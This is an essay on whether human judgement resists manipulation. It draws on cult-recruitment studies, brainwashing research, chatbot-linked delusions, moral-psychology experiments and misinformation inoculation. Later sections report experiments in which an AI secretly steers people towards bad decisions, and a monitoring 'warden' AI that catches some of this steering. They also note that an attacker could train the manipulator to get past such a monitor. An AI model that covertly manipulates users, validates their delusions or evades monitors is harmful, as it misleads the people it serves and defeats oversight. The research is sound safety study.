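The best figures come from Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics who spent nearly seven years studying the Unification Church. Outsiders often call its members Moonies, after its founder, Sun Myung Moon. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (2011), Barker recalls being puzzled by a young member called Matthew. He had a good history degree from Cambridge but worked long hours handing out tracts and selling flowers on the street, and was prepared to marry someone he had never met.

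Barker insisted on independent funding, and on a complete list of the British members so that she could randomly select whom to interview. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time. BRIN, a catalogue of British data on religion, lists her questionnaires from 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to.

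To see how well recruitment worked, Eileen Barker followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent did not join, and most who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator (1984), reviewing her book *The Making of a Moonie*, reports that 4% of workshop volunteers were full-time members two years later.

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter had found much the same in the United States, where he followed 104 people through a 21-day series of workshops (*Psychological induction into the large-group*, 1980). Of these, 71% dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. The table converts both studies to a starting group of 1,000.

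| Stage | Barker, London area | Galanter, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Attended the first workshop | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Continued after two days | No figure | 290 |
| Joined | About 100 | About 90 |
| Full-time members after two years | About 40 | No figure |

In Barker's group, one person in ten joined and about four in ten of those stayed for two years, which is about 4% of the group. If the joiners had kept leaving at the same rate, about one of the original 1,000 would have remained after ten years. The real number was probably higher, because people who have stayed for years are less likely to leave than newcomers.

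Other accounts of Barker's results differ slightly. In one, 8% joined for more than a week and just under 4% remained after two years. The economist Laurence Iannaccone, quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*, says that "fewer than 25%" joined for more than a week and 5% were full-time members after one year. The figures presumably depend on what counts as joining, but in every account very few people stayed.

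Workshop guests had also already shown some interest. According to Iannaccone, fewer than one in 200 of those who visited a Moonie centre were still in the movement two years later. If that is right, and 4% of workshop guests stayed, then at most about one visitor in eight went on to a workshop, so most people the movement approached never attended the supposedly irresistible workshops.

### Did people see through the message?

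A person can refuse to join a movement without having noticed anything wrong with its message, so these figures are weaker evidence of good human judgement than they seem.

Galanter's questionnaires help to separate the two. After the first two days, the people who chose to continue felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who went home, so what people thought of the message clearly mattered at that point. Among those who continued, the people who joined held the same beliefs as those who dropped out later and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker personal ties outside it.

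So about 20% of Galanter's original group found the church as convincing as the eventual converts did, and still left. We therefore can't count every refusal as a case of someone seeing through the message. Someone with a close family has more to lose by joining a demanding movement, and may reasonably decide that it isn't worth it. The groups were small, however, with about nine joiners and 21 late dropouts, so Galanter could easily have missed a modest difference in belief.

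Personal ties also appear in the best-known theory of conversion, which the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark published in 1965. They had studied the same church when it was an obscure sect on the American West Coast. Greil and Rudy, in *What Have We Learned from Process Models*, describe the theory as seven stages that everyone must pass through to convert. A future convert feels under strain, tends to see problems in religious terms, and is looking for a new faith. She meets the movement at a turning point in her life and becomes attached to one of its members. Her ties to outsiders are weak or become weak, and she spends a lot of time with the group.

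If all seven stages are necessary and half of people pass each one, fewer than one in 100 will convert (0.5⁷ = 0.8%). So a low conversion rate doesn't require strong resistance at any stage. Some stages, such as being at a turning point in life, have nothing to do with how well a person judges.

Lofland and Stark based their theory on the life histories of converts, which can't show how many other people felt the same strain and never joined anything. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, complains that few studies of such movements used control groups. One study explained membership by nine motives, including the search for a family, rebellion, idealism and dead-end jobs. She remarks that someone who read enough of this literature might wonder why all young adults hadn't joined.

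Company can also help people resist recruitment. At one of the church's residential workshops in Barrytown, New York, five participants managed to meet privately and compare notes, although the organisers normally paired each guest with a member. One of the five later wrote that these conversations seemed to have helped keep them out of the church, and that, as far as the writer knew, none of them joined. However, another of the five had a psychotic episode on the sixth day.

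### Is 4% a small number?

Some of Barker's critics find it remarkable that a short workshop could turn one guest in 25 into a full-time member for two years. They note that only about 1% of people at Billy Graham's Christian rallies answered his call to come forward, and that those people then went home to their families and jobs. They argue that mind control can exist even if it fails on most people, and compare it to a fishing net that most fish swim through.

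The comparison with the rallies isn't fair, because the workshop guests had agreed to stay for at least a couple of days, while many people at a rally had presumably come out of curiosity or were already Christians. But the critics are right that a method can be powerful for a few people and useless for everyone else. We don't know how much of the 4% was due to the movement's methods. To find out, we would have to invite similar people to an equally friendly retreat run by, say, an ordinary charity, and count how many were working for it full time two years later.

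The figures are strong evidence against the idea that the church had found a universal input, one that misleads most people. They are less informative about inputs that mislead one particular person. Barker, in *New Religious Movements*, estimates that there could be more than 2,000 such movements in Europe, with very different beliefs and ways of life. Someone who walks out of a Unification workshop might have stayed with a different group. Barker notes that some people move happily between several movements, especially the less demanding ones. But the total number of committed members is small, which suggests that most people don't ordinarily meet a movement that suits their weak points.

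A movement that holds a few workshops a month also can't try out many versions of its message. The Spectator describes hosts who showered guests with attention and never left them alone, and calls these methods salesmanship on a larger scale. In Liverpool, someone flattered Barker by telling her that she had a beautiful nose. These methods apply only weak optimisation pressure, so we can't infer from the guests' resistance how they would cope with a much stronger search for messages that persuade them.

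Barker (1986) reports that psychological tests comparing converts with the general population found little evidence that the few who joined were abnormally weak, though some clinical psychologists dispute those results. If the tests are right, many people who are safe from such movements now might be less safe after a divorce or a move to an unfamiliar city.

### Prisoners in China

The word "brainwashing" comes from a much harsher setting, Communist China. After taking power in 1949, the Communists used confession, group criticism and study to try to change the political beliefs of prisoners and intellectuals. They called this thought reform. The interrogators could threaten prisoners and hold them for years, so if anyone could overwrite another person's values, we would expect these interrogators to have done it.

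The two classic studies of brainwashing are by Robert Lifton and Edgar Schein. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, says they found that the techniques generally achieved only compliance, even in the short term. A prisoner who confesses to stop the questioning may not believe his confession. Richardson adds that Lifton rejected using ideas about brainwashing in legal attacks on cults.

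This evidence is thin, though. Lifton studied 40 people and described only 11 in detail, and Schein's original work covered 15 American civilians who had come home from Chinese prisons. Lifton's subjects had left China too, and wholehearted converts to Communism would have been more likely to stay. Richardson is a leading critic of brainwashing theories, so he has taken a side in the dispute over what Lifton and Schein showed.

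Even if the change did fade after release, we can't be sure why. The prisoners may never have lost their old values, or they may have returned to their old views because they had returned to their old friends. On the second explanation, their values would have depended on the company they kept, both in prison and after release.

### The quarrel over brainwashing

In the 1970s the American psychologist Margaret Singer and others argued that cults had developed a version of brainwashing that didn't need prisons. According to Richardson, they believed that recruiters had replaced physical force with psychological pressure, such as affection and guilt, and that this worked even better. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they renounced the group.

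Richardson objects that such a powerful technique should have produced much larger movements. His best example is The Family, formerly the Children of God. More than 57,000 young people had joined it over 25 years, but it had only about 3,000 adult members left. Barker reports in *New Religious Movements* that two-thirds of The Family's members belonged to the second or third generation, so even fewer of the original converts may have remained. She adds that movements and their opponents both play down this turnover, movements because it shows that people found them disappointing, and opponents because it contradicts their claim that members are victims of irresistible mind control.

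The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended a more modest theory. Zablocki (2005) uses "brainwashing" for a process that deepens the commitment of people who have already converted, so that leaving becomes very hard. He accepts that movements don't recruit people this way. He distances himself from Singer and says that no scientist could test whether somebody had lost her free will. In his *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), brainwashing is just one of several things that make it hard to leave. He compares its victims with abused wives, who may feel unable to leave their husbands although some of them eventually do.

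The psychologist Dick Anthony wrote a 103-page reply. Zablocki divided it into 98 propositions and concluded that none was a correct and relevant criticism of his theory. It is hard to give that conclusion much weight, because Zablocki was judging criticism of his own work and found none of it valid. Anthony had asked some reasonable questions, such as what could be measured about the feeling of being trapped, and whether converts to strict movements really find it harder to leave than other believers do. Researchers could test the second by recording how satisfied members of different religions are and checking a few years later whether equally unhappy members had left strict movements less often.

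This would also answer part of *The Brainwashing Myth*, an essay by a scholar of religion who rejects brainwashing as untestable. That objection applies more to claims about stolen free will than to Zablocki's theory. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing* (2020) attributes much of the deadlock to vague terms, since some writers use "brainwashing" for a state of mind and others for a programme that a group carries out. The two are different because a group can carry out such a programme without changing anyone's mind.

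In the 1980s the American Psychological Association put Singer in charge of a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. The association's *Memorandum* (1987) rejected the group's report because it lacked "scientific rigor" and an even-handed approach. Jeffrey Fisher, one of two outside reviewers, wrote that the task force had to work in an area with no good data. The other, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, said that psychologists knew little about techniques of persuasion and control and should admit it.

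Opponents of the brainwashing theory have often cited this decision as a scientific verdict against it. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* quotes a claim that the association had declared such theories unscientific. But when the board rejected the report, it said in the same memorandum that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue.

### Would the converts call it a mistake?

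Perhaps the people who joined were not misled. A young man who leaves a strict movement after two years may look back on it as others look back on a first marriage or a spell in the army. By the standard of later judgement, joining was a mistake only if he comes to think it was.

Many members did seem to benefit. Richardson cites research that found less distress, less illegal drug use and more compassion among members of new religions. In one study, Unification Church members felt they were getting more out of their religion than similar young Presbyterians and Catholics did. But satisfied members may not yet have discovered what is wrong, and the members a movement lets researchers meet may not be typical. Langone notes in *Research on Destructive Cults* that Galanter had almost full cooperation from the Unification Church, while another team sent 100 questionnaires to members of various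 groups and received no replies.

Former members are free to complain, but their accounts depend on how they left. Barker (1986) says studies have repeatedly found that people who left by choice condemn their old movement considerably less than people who were deprogrammed. Richardson suggests this is because deprogrammers teach their captives the brainwashing theory. A deprogramming counts as a success when the person agrees that the movement brainwashed her, so her later judgement is partly shaped by the deprogrammers.

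That can't be the whole explanation, because deprogramming wasn't random. Parents were probably more likely to hire kidnappers when a movement seemed especially harmful. Two American surveys show how much results depend on which former members are studied. In one, 70% of the 426 former members had been deprogrammed, and they had spent an average of 2.7 years in their groups. In the other, 13% of 301 had been deprogrammed, and the average was 6.7 years. Langone adds that the most damaged leavers may be the hardest to find. One researcher who looked for 60 former members of a therapy group found only 20.

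Some former members describe plain deception. A woman whom the Moonies recruited near San Francisco in 1979 said they had invited her to a farm run by a "small semi-professional collective" called the Creative Community Project. She wasn't religious and didn't like it when the talk turned to God, but her hosts were so kind and sincere that she went along to avoid upsetting them. She decided to visit because of false information, so she made the same kind of mistake as the citizen who heard false figures about the tax. Her reluctance to offend her hosts is different, because it is a decent impulse that usually serves people well, but here it kept her somewhere she might otherwise have left.

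False information explains less about the people who stayed. Full-time members know which church they belong to. The New York Review of Books discusses a memoir by Chris Edwards, who recalled feeling high from the group's happiness and became a full-time member barely six weeks after his first dinner with them. By the time he joined full-time, he was bringing in newcomers, and when he phoned home, another member listened to the call. This sounds more like a change in what he cared about, but his many new beliefs about God and the world may have caused that change.

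Whatever happened to these people usually didn't last, and lasting is one of the conditions for value corruption. Barker (2011) reports that a large majority of even the first generation born into the Unification Church have left it. If a whole childhood in a movement doesn't usually fix someone's values for life, it would be surprising if a few weeks of workshops did. The movements' opponents seem to have had no more control over people. Barker says that members whose parents had them kidnapped frequently went back more fanatical than before.

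### Jonestown

Some converts never had a chance to reconsider. In November 1978 gunmen killed the American congressman Leo Ryan and four companions after he visited Jonestown, a settlement in Guyana that belonged to a church called the People's Temple. Within hours the church's leader, Jim Jones, and more than 900 of his followers were dead, most from poison. Barker (1986) writes that the babies died first, then the older children, then the adults, in a ritual the community had rehearsed several times.

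Nearly 300 of the roughly 900 dead were under 17, and the youngest had no choice. We don't know how many of the adults sincerely judged that they and their children should die. Several people were shot as they tried to escape into the jungle, so others may have drunk the poison because they saw no way out. The rehearsals may also have misled people into thinking it was safe to obey.

Some probably did, and it is very hard to argue that they were not mistaken. They died, so we can't ask what they thought of the choice later. But we can ask what these parents would have said when they first joined a church led by an ordained minister. It is hard to imagine that they would have advised killing their children if they had been well informed and under no pressure. Someone who thinks there is no fact about whether such a choice is right could still refuse to call it an error, but few people will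 find that view attractive here.

The claim that converts weren't in error may hold for many Moonies, but not for everyone who has followed a movement. Jonestown shows that a group can lead some adults into a catastrophic misjudgement, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how often this happens. Barker points out that the People's Temple differed from most new religions in important ways, including in having many poor members. Even the anticult movement, which was looking for dangerous groups, had not mentioned the Temple in its literature before 1978.

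### Delusions in long conversations with chatbots

Since 2025 doctors and journalists have described a new kind of case, in which someone talks to a chatbot for weeks or months and comes to believe something bizarre. The press calls this "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses a more neutral term, because nobody has established that the chatbots cause it, and points out that most of these people have delusions without other symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations. Typically they start by using the chatbot for everyday purposes, then gradually develop unusual beliefs as the chatbot affirms and amplifies them.

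*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 4,761 conversations that 19 people supplied, containing about 391,000 messages. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a minority must have been extremely long. Nine participants developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about travelling faster than light, and nine discussed whether the AI was sentient. Four felt that they had supernatural powers, and three felt that somebody was watching them.

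A larger study collected 185 reports of harm to mental health from a survey. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), the researchers judged that 102 of the reports (55.1%) involved delusions. Of these, 57% included grandiose beliefs and 34% beliefs about persecution. The figures for all 185 reports were:

| Feature | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Loss of insight | 40.5% |
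| Earlier mental illness of any kind | 32.4% |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 31.9% |
| Intensive use | 22.7% |
| Loss of sleep | 15.7% |
| Compulsive use | 13.0% |
| Earlier psychosis | 5.9% |

None of these percentages measures the risk to an ordinary user, because the survey was about harm and provides no information about people who use chatbots without being harmed. To estimate that risk, researchers would have to follow a large sample of users and count how many developed delusions.

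They would also need to know how many would have done so anyway. Suppose three people in 10,000 develop a psychotic illness each year. A hundred million chatbot users would then include 30,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of these people would talk to a chatbot about their delusions because they talked to it about everything else. Losing sleep and using a chatbot compulsively could be causes of the illness or early signs of it.

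About two-thirds of the reports didn't mention any earlier mental illness. This is weak evidence that chatbots can harm people who were previously well, because a brief report may leave out a diagnosis, and some people may have been developing an illness for the first time anyway. 59 reports described the chatbot as validating someone's beliefs, so at least 43 of the 102 reports of delusions didn't mention this. Chatbots may be involved in some delusions without endorsing them, or people may have left the validation out of their reports.

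The evidence fits the idea that chatbots amplify delusions better than the idea that they create them from nothing. A friend who heard about faster-than-light travel for the tenth time would probably express doubt or change the subject, and a chatbot that keeps agreeing removes that check. But even amplification is a causal claim, because it means the belief would have been weaker or shorter-lived without the chatbot. Companies sometimes replace a model with one that agrees with users less readily, and researchers could compare how many users developed delusions before and after the change, preferably in places that received the new model at different times.

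Everyone at a Unification workshop heard much the same lectures, but a chatbot's replies depend on what the user has just written. A conversation of thousands of messages may therefore expose a weakness specific to one person, even if nobody is looking for it. Most of the resulting errors are about facts, such as whether a theory is true or whether somebody is watching the user. The belief that a chatbot is sentient is closer to a question of value, because someone who believes it may feel obliged to make sacrifices for the chatbot. Whether that would be wrong depends partly on whether the chatbot can feel anything.

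## Can reflection and discussion protect people's judgement?

Someone who has spent weeks discussing faster-than-light travel with a chatbot could still stop and ask whether any of it makes sense. An image classifier can't do that. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this difference as an objection to Dai's view in the discussion of Dai's posts. He expected people's quick value judgements to be horribly wrong anywhere outside current environments. But people can also reason slowly, and they have some idea of what they know and don't know. Shah thought this should help them notice adversarial examples, so it wasn't obvious to him that explicit reasoning would fail as badly as intuition.

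Dai accepted that reasoning might eventually reach the right answers if people had enough time and friendly people to talk to. But he thought it could often be wrong for a long time first, and that perhaps only the small fraction of people who are especially good at it would ever get there. He also suggested that reasoning has its own adversarial examples, which are extremely persuasive but wrong arguments. Shah agreed on balance, but thought the case against reasoning was less clear because reasoning had worked in environments very different from that of our ancestors.

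Noticing that a case is strange can help protect people's judgement only if the case looks strange. Almost anyone would be wary of Dai's game full of sentient creatures, but a bad argument can consist of ordinary-looking steps about ordinary things.

### Two checks that can fail together

Dai thought that intuition and reasoning check each other, because we feel confused when they disagree. He noted that this fails if both are wrong in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true and finds reasons for it. It also fails if one feels so certain that we ignore the other. Even when the check works, a confused person still has to act and may not know how. Dai guessed that the check often protects people from one another but would probably fail under stronger optimisation pressure.

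He asked Shah whether anyone had tried combining different kinds of judge to protect image classifiers. Shah said that, from what colleagues had told him, networks with different designs tend to share adversarial examples, so combining several mostly doesn't help. Methods that work quite differently, such as labelling a picture by finding the most similar known pictures, tend to be more robust, but Shah didn't know whether anyone had combined them with networks. A second judge therefore helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. The same limit may apply to people, because reasoning about values often starts from intuitions and may inherit their errors.

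Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, took almost the opposite view to Shah. He thought that reflection is the danger, because it can lead people anywhere, and that low-level instincts are the safeguard. His example was a grand theory of society according to which we must kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, while we feel in our gut that this is wrong.

Suppose a man believes such a theory about landlords. His horror of killing comes from the long experience of his ancestors and his society, so Greene's argument gives us reason to trust it. The theory is a forecast about a whole society, and nobody has a good record of making such forecasts. Slepnev is right that the man should listen to his gut, but he would reach the same answer if he kept reasoning carefully after finding a theory he liked. He could notice that other people have promised golden ages on similar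 terms and been wrong, and that if he is wrong too, nobody can bring the landlords back.

People who organise mass killings usually manipulate gut feelings too. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to rats, and Hutu extremists called Tutsis cockroaches, using disgust to support the theory. People can also feel no instinctive objection to something terrible. Many slave-owners had grown up with slavery and seem to have felt quite comfortable with it, and someone who trusted only that feeling would have had no reason to listen to abolitionists.

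Dai later concluded that we should treat intuition and reasoning as safety checks for each other. The simplest version would be to act only when both support the action. That would save the landlords, because the man would lose little by refusing to kill them. It would have helped the slaves less, because a slave-owner who waited until freeing them felt right would have kept them in the meantime.

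### When philosophers stop to think

Professional philosophers should be better than most people at checking their intuitions. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two versions of the trolley problem, in random order. In one, somebody flips a switch to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. In the other, somebody saves the five by pushing a person in front of the boxcar or dropping him through a trapdoor.

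Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were asked to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, other versions of the case, and other ways of describing it. They took about twice as long as the rest, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49.

The order of the cases shouldn't affect whether the two acts are equally bad, but it had a large effect on the answers:

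| Share who rated both acts the same | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw the push | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw the trapdoor | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

At least 30% of the ethics specialists would apparently have given a different answer if they had seen the cases in the other order. There were only 99 of them, so this estimate is rough, and they may not be more susceptible than other philosophers. The instruction to reflect did change people's views, since 39% of those who received it rated the acts equally, compared with 54% of those who didn't. But it didn't detectably reduce the order effect.

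Participants also chose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky option when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% did when they were described as people saved. Among other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who already knew about this framing effect, or even claimed expertise on it, were no less affected by it.

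Everyone then saw a similar disaster with the opposite wording, and their choices were closer to an even split. Schwitzgebel and Cushman count this as another irrelevant effect of order. It may also mean that people partly correct for a wording once they have seen the alternative. If so, showing them both wordings would be more useful than telling them to think harder.

People can't reflect much on a question in a minute and a half alone. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results, and still doubt that the order of the cases would sway someone like Judith Thomson, who wrote at length about the trolley problem. But they found no level of expertise that reduced the effect of order.

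Their earlier research had suggested that the order of the cases could also change which general principles philosophers accepted. That would be more worrying, because philosophers would be adjusting their reasoning to fit a faulty intuition instead of using it to correct the intuition. The 2015 experiment didn't reproduce that result. However, philosophers who had read about the trapdoor were more likely than those who had read about the push to say that it is morally better to harm someone in person (32% against 22%).

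A later experiment had slightly more favourable results for philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of irrelevant influence. In one case, a man can draw a shark away from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended on whether the question mentioned the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed, while philosophers' answers didn't detectably change. But the wording of the disease problem still affected the philosophers, and the overall difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

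### Talking it over

Dai's hopes for reasoning depended partly on discussion, which helps a lot with some problems. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Of those who worked alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of small groups. Most people can recognise the right answer to this puzzle once somebody explains it, so one member who sees it can convince the others. Moral questions rarely have answers that can be demonstrated so clearly, and a group may follow its majority or its most persuasive speaker instead.

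In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie asked people from two Colorado cities to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups with others from their own city. Groups from liberal Boulder mostly became more liberal, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs mostly became more conservative. If a question has a right answer and the two cities moved apart on it, at most one of them can have moved closer to that answer.

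The political scientist James Fishkin tries to prevent drift towards extremes in his "deliberative polls" by giving a random sample of citizens trained moderators and balanced reading material. He and his colleagues report no regular drift of this kind. But whoever decides which material is balanced could have a lot of influence over the result. Discussion works best when the participants make different errors, as is also true of combining image classifiers.

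### Learning the tricks

If people can't rely on reflection in general, they might at least learn to recognise particular tricks. Psychological inoculation exposes them to a weak form of manipulation and explains how it works, in the hope that they will resist stronger forms later. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five short videos about common manipulation techniques for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. The online game *Bad News* does something similar.

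Researchers disagree about whether this training makes people better at telling true from false or just more suspicious. Suppose someone believes 60% of the true posts she sees and 40% of the false ones. The table shows two ways training might change her.

| | True posts believed | False posts believed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% |
| Equally discerning, but more suspicious | 44% | 26% |
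| More discerning | 65% | 30% |

If an experiment used only false posts, the training that made a reader suspicious would look better, even though it also made her reject many more true posts.

An early experiment on *Bad News* came close to this mistake, since it used 18 false posts and only three true ones. It found that the game lowered people's ratings of the false posts by 0.60 standard deviations more than an unrelated game did. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of students repeated the experiment on 353 people in total, with eight true posts and 24 false ones. Among those who played *Bad News*, belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations, but belief in true posts fell by 0.51, so the players had become more suspicious but no better at telling true posts from false ones. An earlier reanalysis of experiments on such games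 had reached the same conclusion.

Larger reviews are more favourable to inoculation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* pooled 42 studies and found that inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of real information by 0.20. An effect of 0.36 means that a randomly chosen person without the training would find a false claim more credible than a randomly chosen person with it about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the training did nothing. Inoculation had no clear effect on whether people intended to share misinformation.

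Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, measured discernment separately from suspicion in 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both improved discernment without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes this as a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis, which covered only eight studies. Sander van der Linden, a member of Simchon's team, helped to create *Bad News*, so confirmation from independent researchers would be useful.

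Apparent improvements can also come from the choice of test questions. In an experiment in India, people were better at judging headlines after playing *Bad News*, but they had seen one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards. When other researchers repeated the experiment and swapped the two sets for half of the participants, they found no significant improvement, so the original improvement probably came from the second set being easier.

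Leder, Schellinger and colleagues report in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that games that train people to spot misinformation work better when they include exercises with feedback. This fits Railton's view that intuitions improve when people find out about their mistakes. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that training focused on accuracy made people slightly better (by 0.11 standard deviations) at spotting false claims in favour of delaying climate action, but made no meaningful difference to their judgements of true claims.

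Good training probably makes people a little more discerning about the news, but it is less clear that it would protect their values. In Sabour's experiment, an assistant with a hidden aim did just as well whether or not it had a list of manipulation tactics, so someone who had learned to spot those tactics might still have followed its advice. Trainers would also find it much harder to give feedback on values, because they would need to know which moral arguments are bad.

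### A warning during the conversation

People could also use a second AI to watch for manipulation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people discuss four decisions with an AI: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which plan to present to a board, and which files a coding assistant could open. In two of the four, the AI secretly tried to steer them towards a bad choice, such as the weaker candidate. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that followed the conversation and privately warned them when it detected manipulation. The warden couldn't block messages.

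The hostile AI succeeded 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it. The rate fell by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for the files and 38 for the board meeting. It fell by 19 points for hiring, which could have been due to chance.

But the warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, participants with a warden made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes mistook a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt at steering. In the investment task, it sometimes treated honest advice about the best average return as manipulation.

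So whether the warden helps depends on how common manipulation is. It prevented about 35 bad decisions in every 100 manipulative conversations and caused about nine in every 100 honest ones. If all bad decisions were equally costly, it would do more harm than good when fewer than about one conversation in five was manipulative:

0.086 / (0.35 + 0.086) ≈ 0.20.

This is probably too harsh on the warden. A manipulator may cause worse losses than an overcautious adviser does, and some of the decisions counted as bad were sensible. For example, people who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder usually offered it the files it needed. But most conversations people have with AI systems are presumably honest, so a practical warden would need far fewer false alarms.

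Why the warnings worked is also unclear. Wachowiak and colleagues ran simulations with AI systems in place of the human participants, and the hostile AI succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden explained its warnings than when it only announced a risk. But the simulated participants followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did. The explanations may have improved people's judgement by helping them reason better, or people may have simply obeyed the warden instead of the hostile AI, in which case anyone who gained control of the warden could steer them.

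More encouragingly, the simulations also showed that a warden doesn't have to be as capable as the manipulator to be useful. The hostile AI succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as itself. However, nobody had trained the hostile AI to get past the warden. A determined attacker would do that, and would find it easier if the two systems had the same weaknesses.

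The researchers could define a best answer for all four decisions. On a moral question, the warden would need its own standard for what counts as a good reason, and Wachowiak and colleagues warn that it might treat some value systems with more suspicion than others.

### The cost of not listening

Someone who can't tell good arguments from bad ones could decide not to let any of them change her mind. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends a limited version of this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all.

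He then read other cranks, several of them almost as convincing as Velikovsky. Their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of the arguments that had convinced him were wrong. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the professors.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, supports him:

odds after the argument = odds before × (chance that it would convince you if the claim were true / chance that it would convince you if the claim were false).

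Suppose a strange claim has a 5% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19. If arguments for true claims convince you 90% of the time and arguments for false ones 30% of the time, a convincing argument triples the odds and raises the probability to about 14%. If both kinds convince you 90% of the time, the probability stays at 5%, however brilliant the argument seems. Optimisation pressure brings people closer to the second case, because a persuader who tries a thousand arguments and presents only the best will nearly always have a convincing one, whether or not the claim is true.

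The man can therefore refuse to kill anyone without first refuting his theory about landlords. A law student who commented on Slate Star Codex gives the real example of *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the United States Supreme Court upheld a law allowing the state to sterilise people without their consent. The student found that nearly everyone on that side had very convincing arguments. Only one justice, Pierce Butler, dissented, and he gave no reasons. He may have followed his Catholic faith or his gut or, as the student says, just been lucky.

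This policy protects bad beliefs as well as good ones. Alexander admits that people mostly reject whatever sounds "weird", and that in some circles the weird idea is that astrology doesn't work. The convert in the strict religion could use the same policy to ignore her sceptical brother. Alexander thinks that people who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but that only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. He is glad that some people take such arguments seriously and others don't. That mix makes sense for a society, but it doesn't help an individual decide which kind of person to be.

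Dai fears that closing oneself off would mostly harm people who hope to improve their values. Someone who is certain that only the glory of her god matters can tell her AI system to block any message that might change her mind. Dai can't do this, because he thinks he still has things to learn about what matters. Doing so would also mean cutting himself off from other people, since they might be passing on messages from somebody else's AI. Those who are certain could protect their own values while trying to change everyone else's, so their views might spread even if they were wrong. Dai says he might be willing to manipulate such people too, especially if they were trying to manipulate him, and that could escalate.

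Even a person who is certain of her values can be misled. The believer still needs to know what would glorify her god, and someone could mislead her about that as easily as the speaker misled the citizen about the tax. Someone with open-minded values also has options between listening to everything and listening to nothing, such as hearing an argument but waiting several months before acting on it. In the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders, most of the AI's effect had faded when the researchers questioned people again five to ten months later. Waiting would probably work less well against a persuader who talked to her every day.

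She could also defer to experts, as Alexander did. Historians can check one another's claims against inscriptions and ruins, which gives an outsider a reason to trust them. The closest equivalent to historians on moral questions may be the ethics professors, but their judgements on the trolley problem depended on which case they saw first.

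## What follows for AI systems that take human judgement as their guide?

Many AI systems learn what to do from human judgement. Companies train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly, and some researchers plan to control much more powerful systems by having people approve or correct their actions. If human value judgements go wrong in strange situations, or when a search finds cases that people misjudge, a system that follows those judgements faithfully will reproduce the errors and may cause new ones.

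Dai's *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* describes two ways AI could corrupt people's values. A system trying to help its users could do it by accident, and systems working for somebody else could do it on purpose.

### Corruption by accident

Dai grants that new technology would cause some of the accidental problems, such as irresistible entertainment, even without AI. He expects AI to make them worse by speeding up invention more than it speeds up our understanding of how to live with inventions.

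To show how an obedient AI could do harm, Dai imagined a world that hasn't yet invented nuclear weapons. Somebody builds an AI that does what its user wants, is extremely good at designing such weapons, and is only slightly better than people at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody had the weapons, but if several countries have the AI, the weapons will probably arrive sooner. Dai worries that some ways of building AI would mostly speed up work on problems whose answers are easy to check, and philosophical problems may not be among them.

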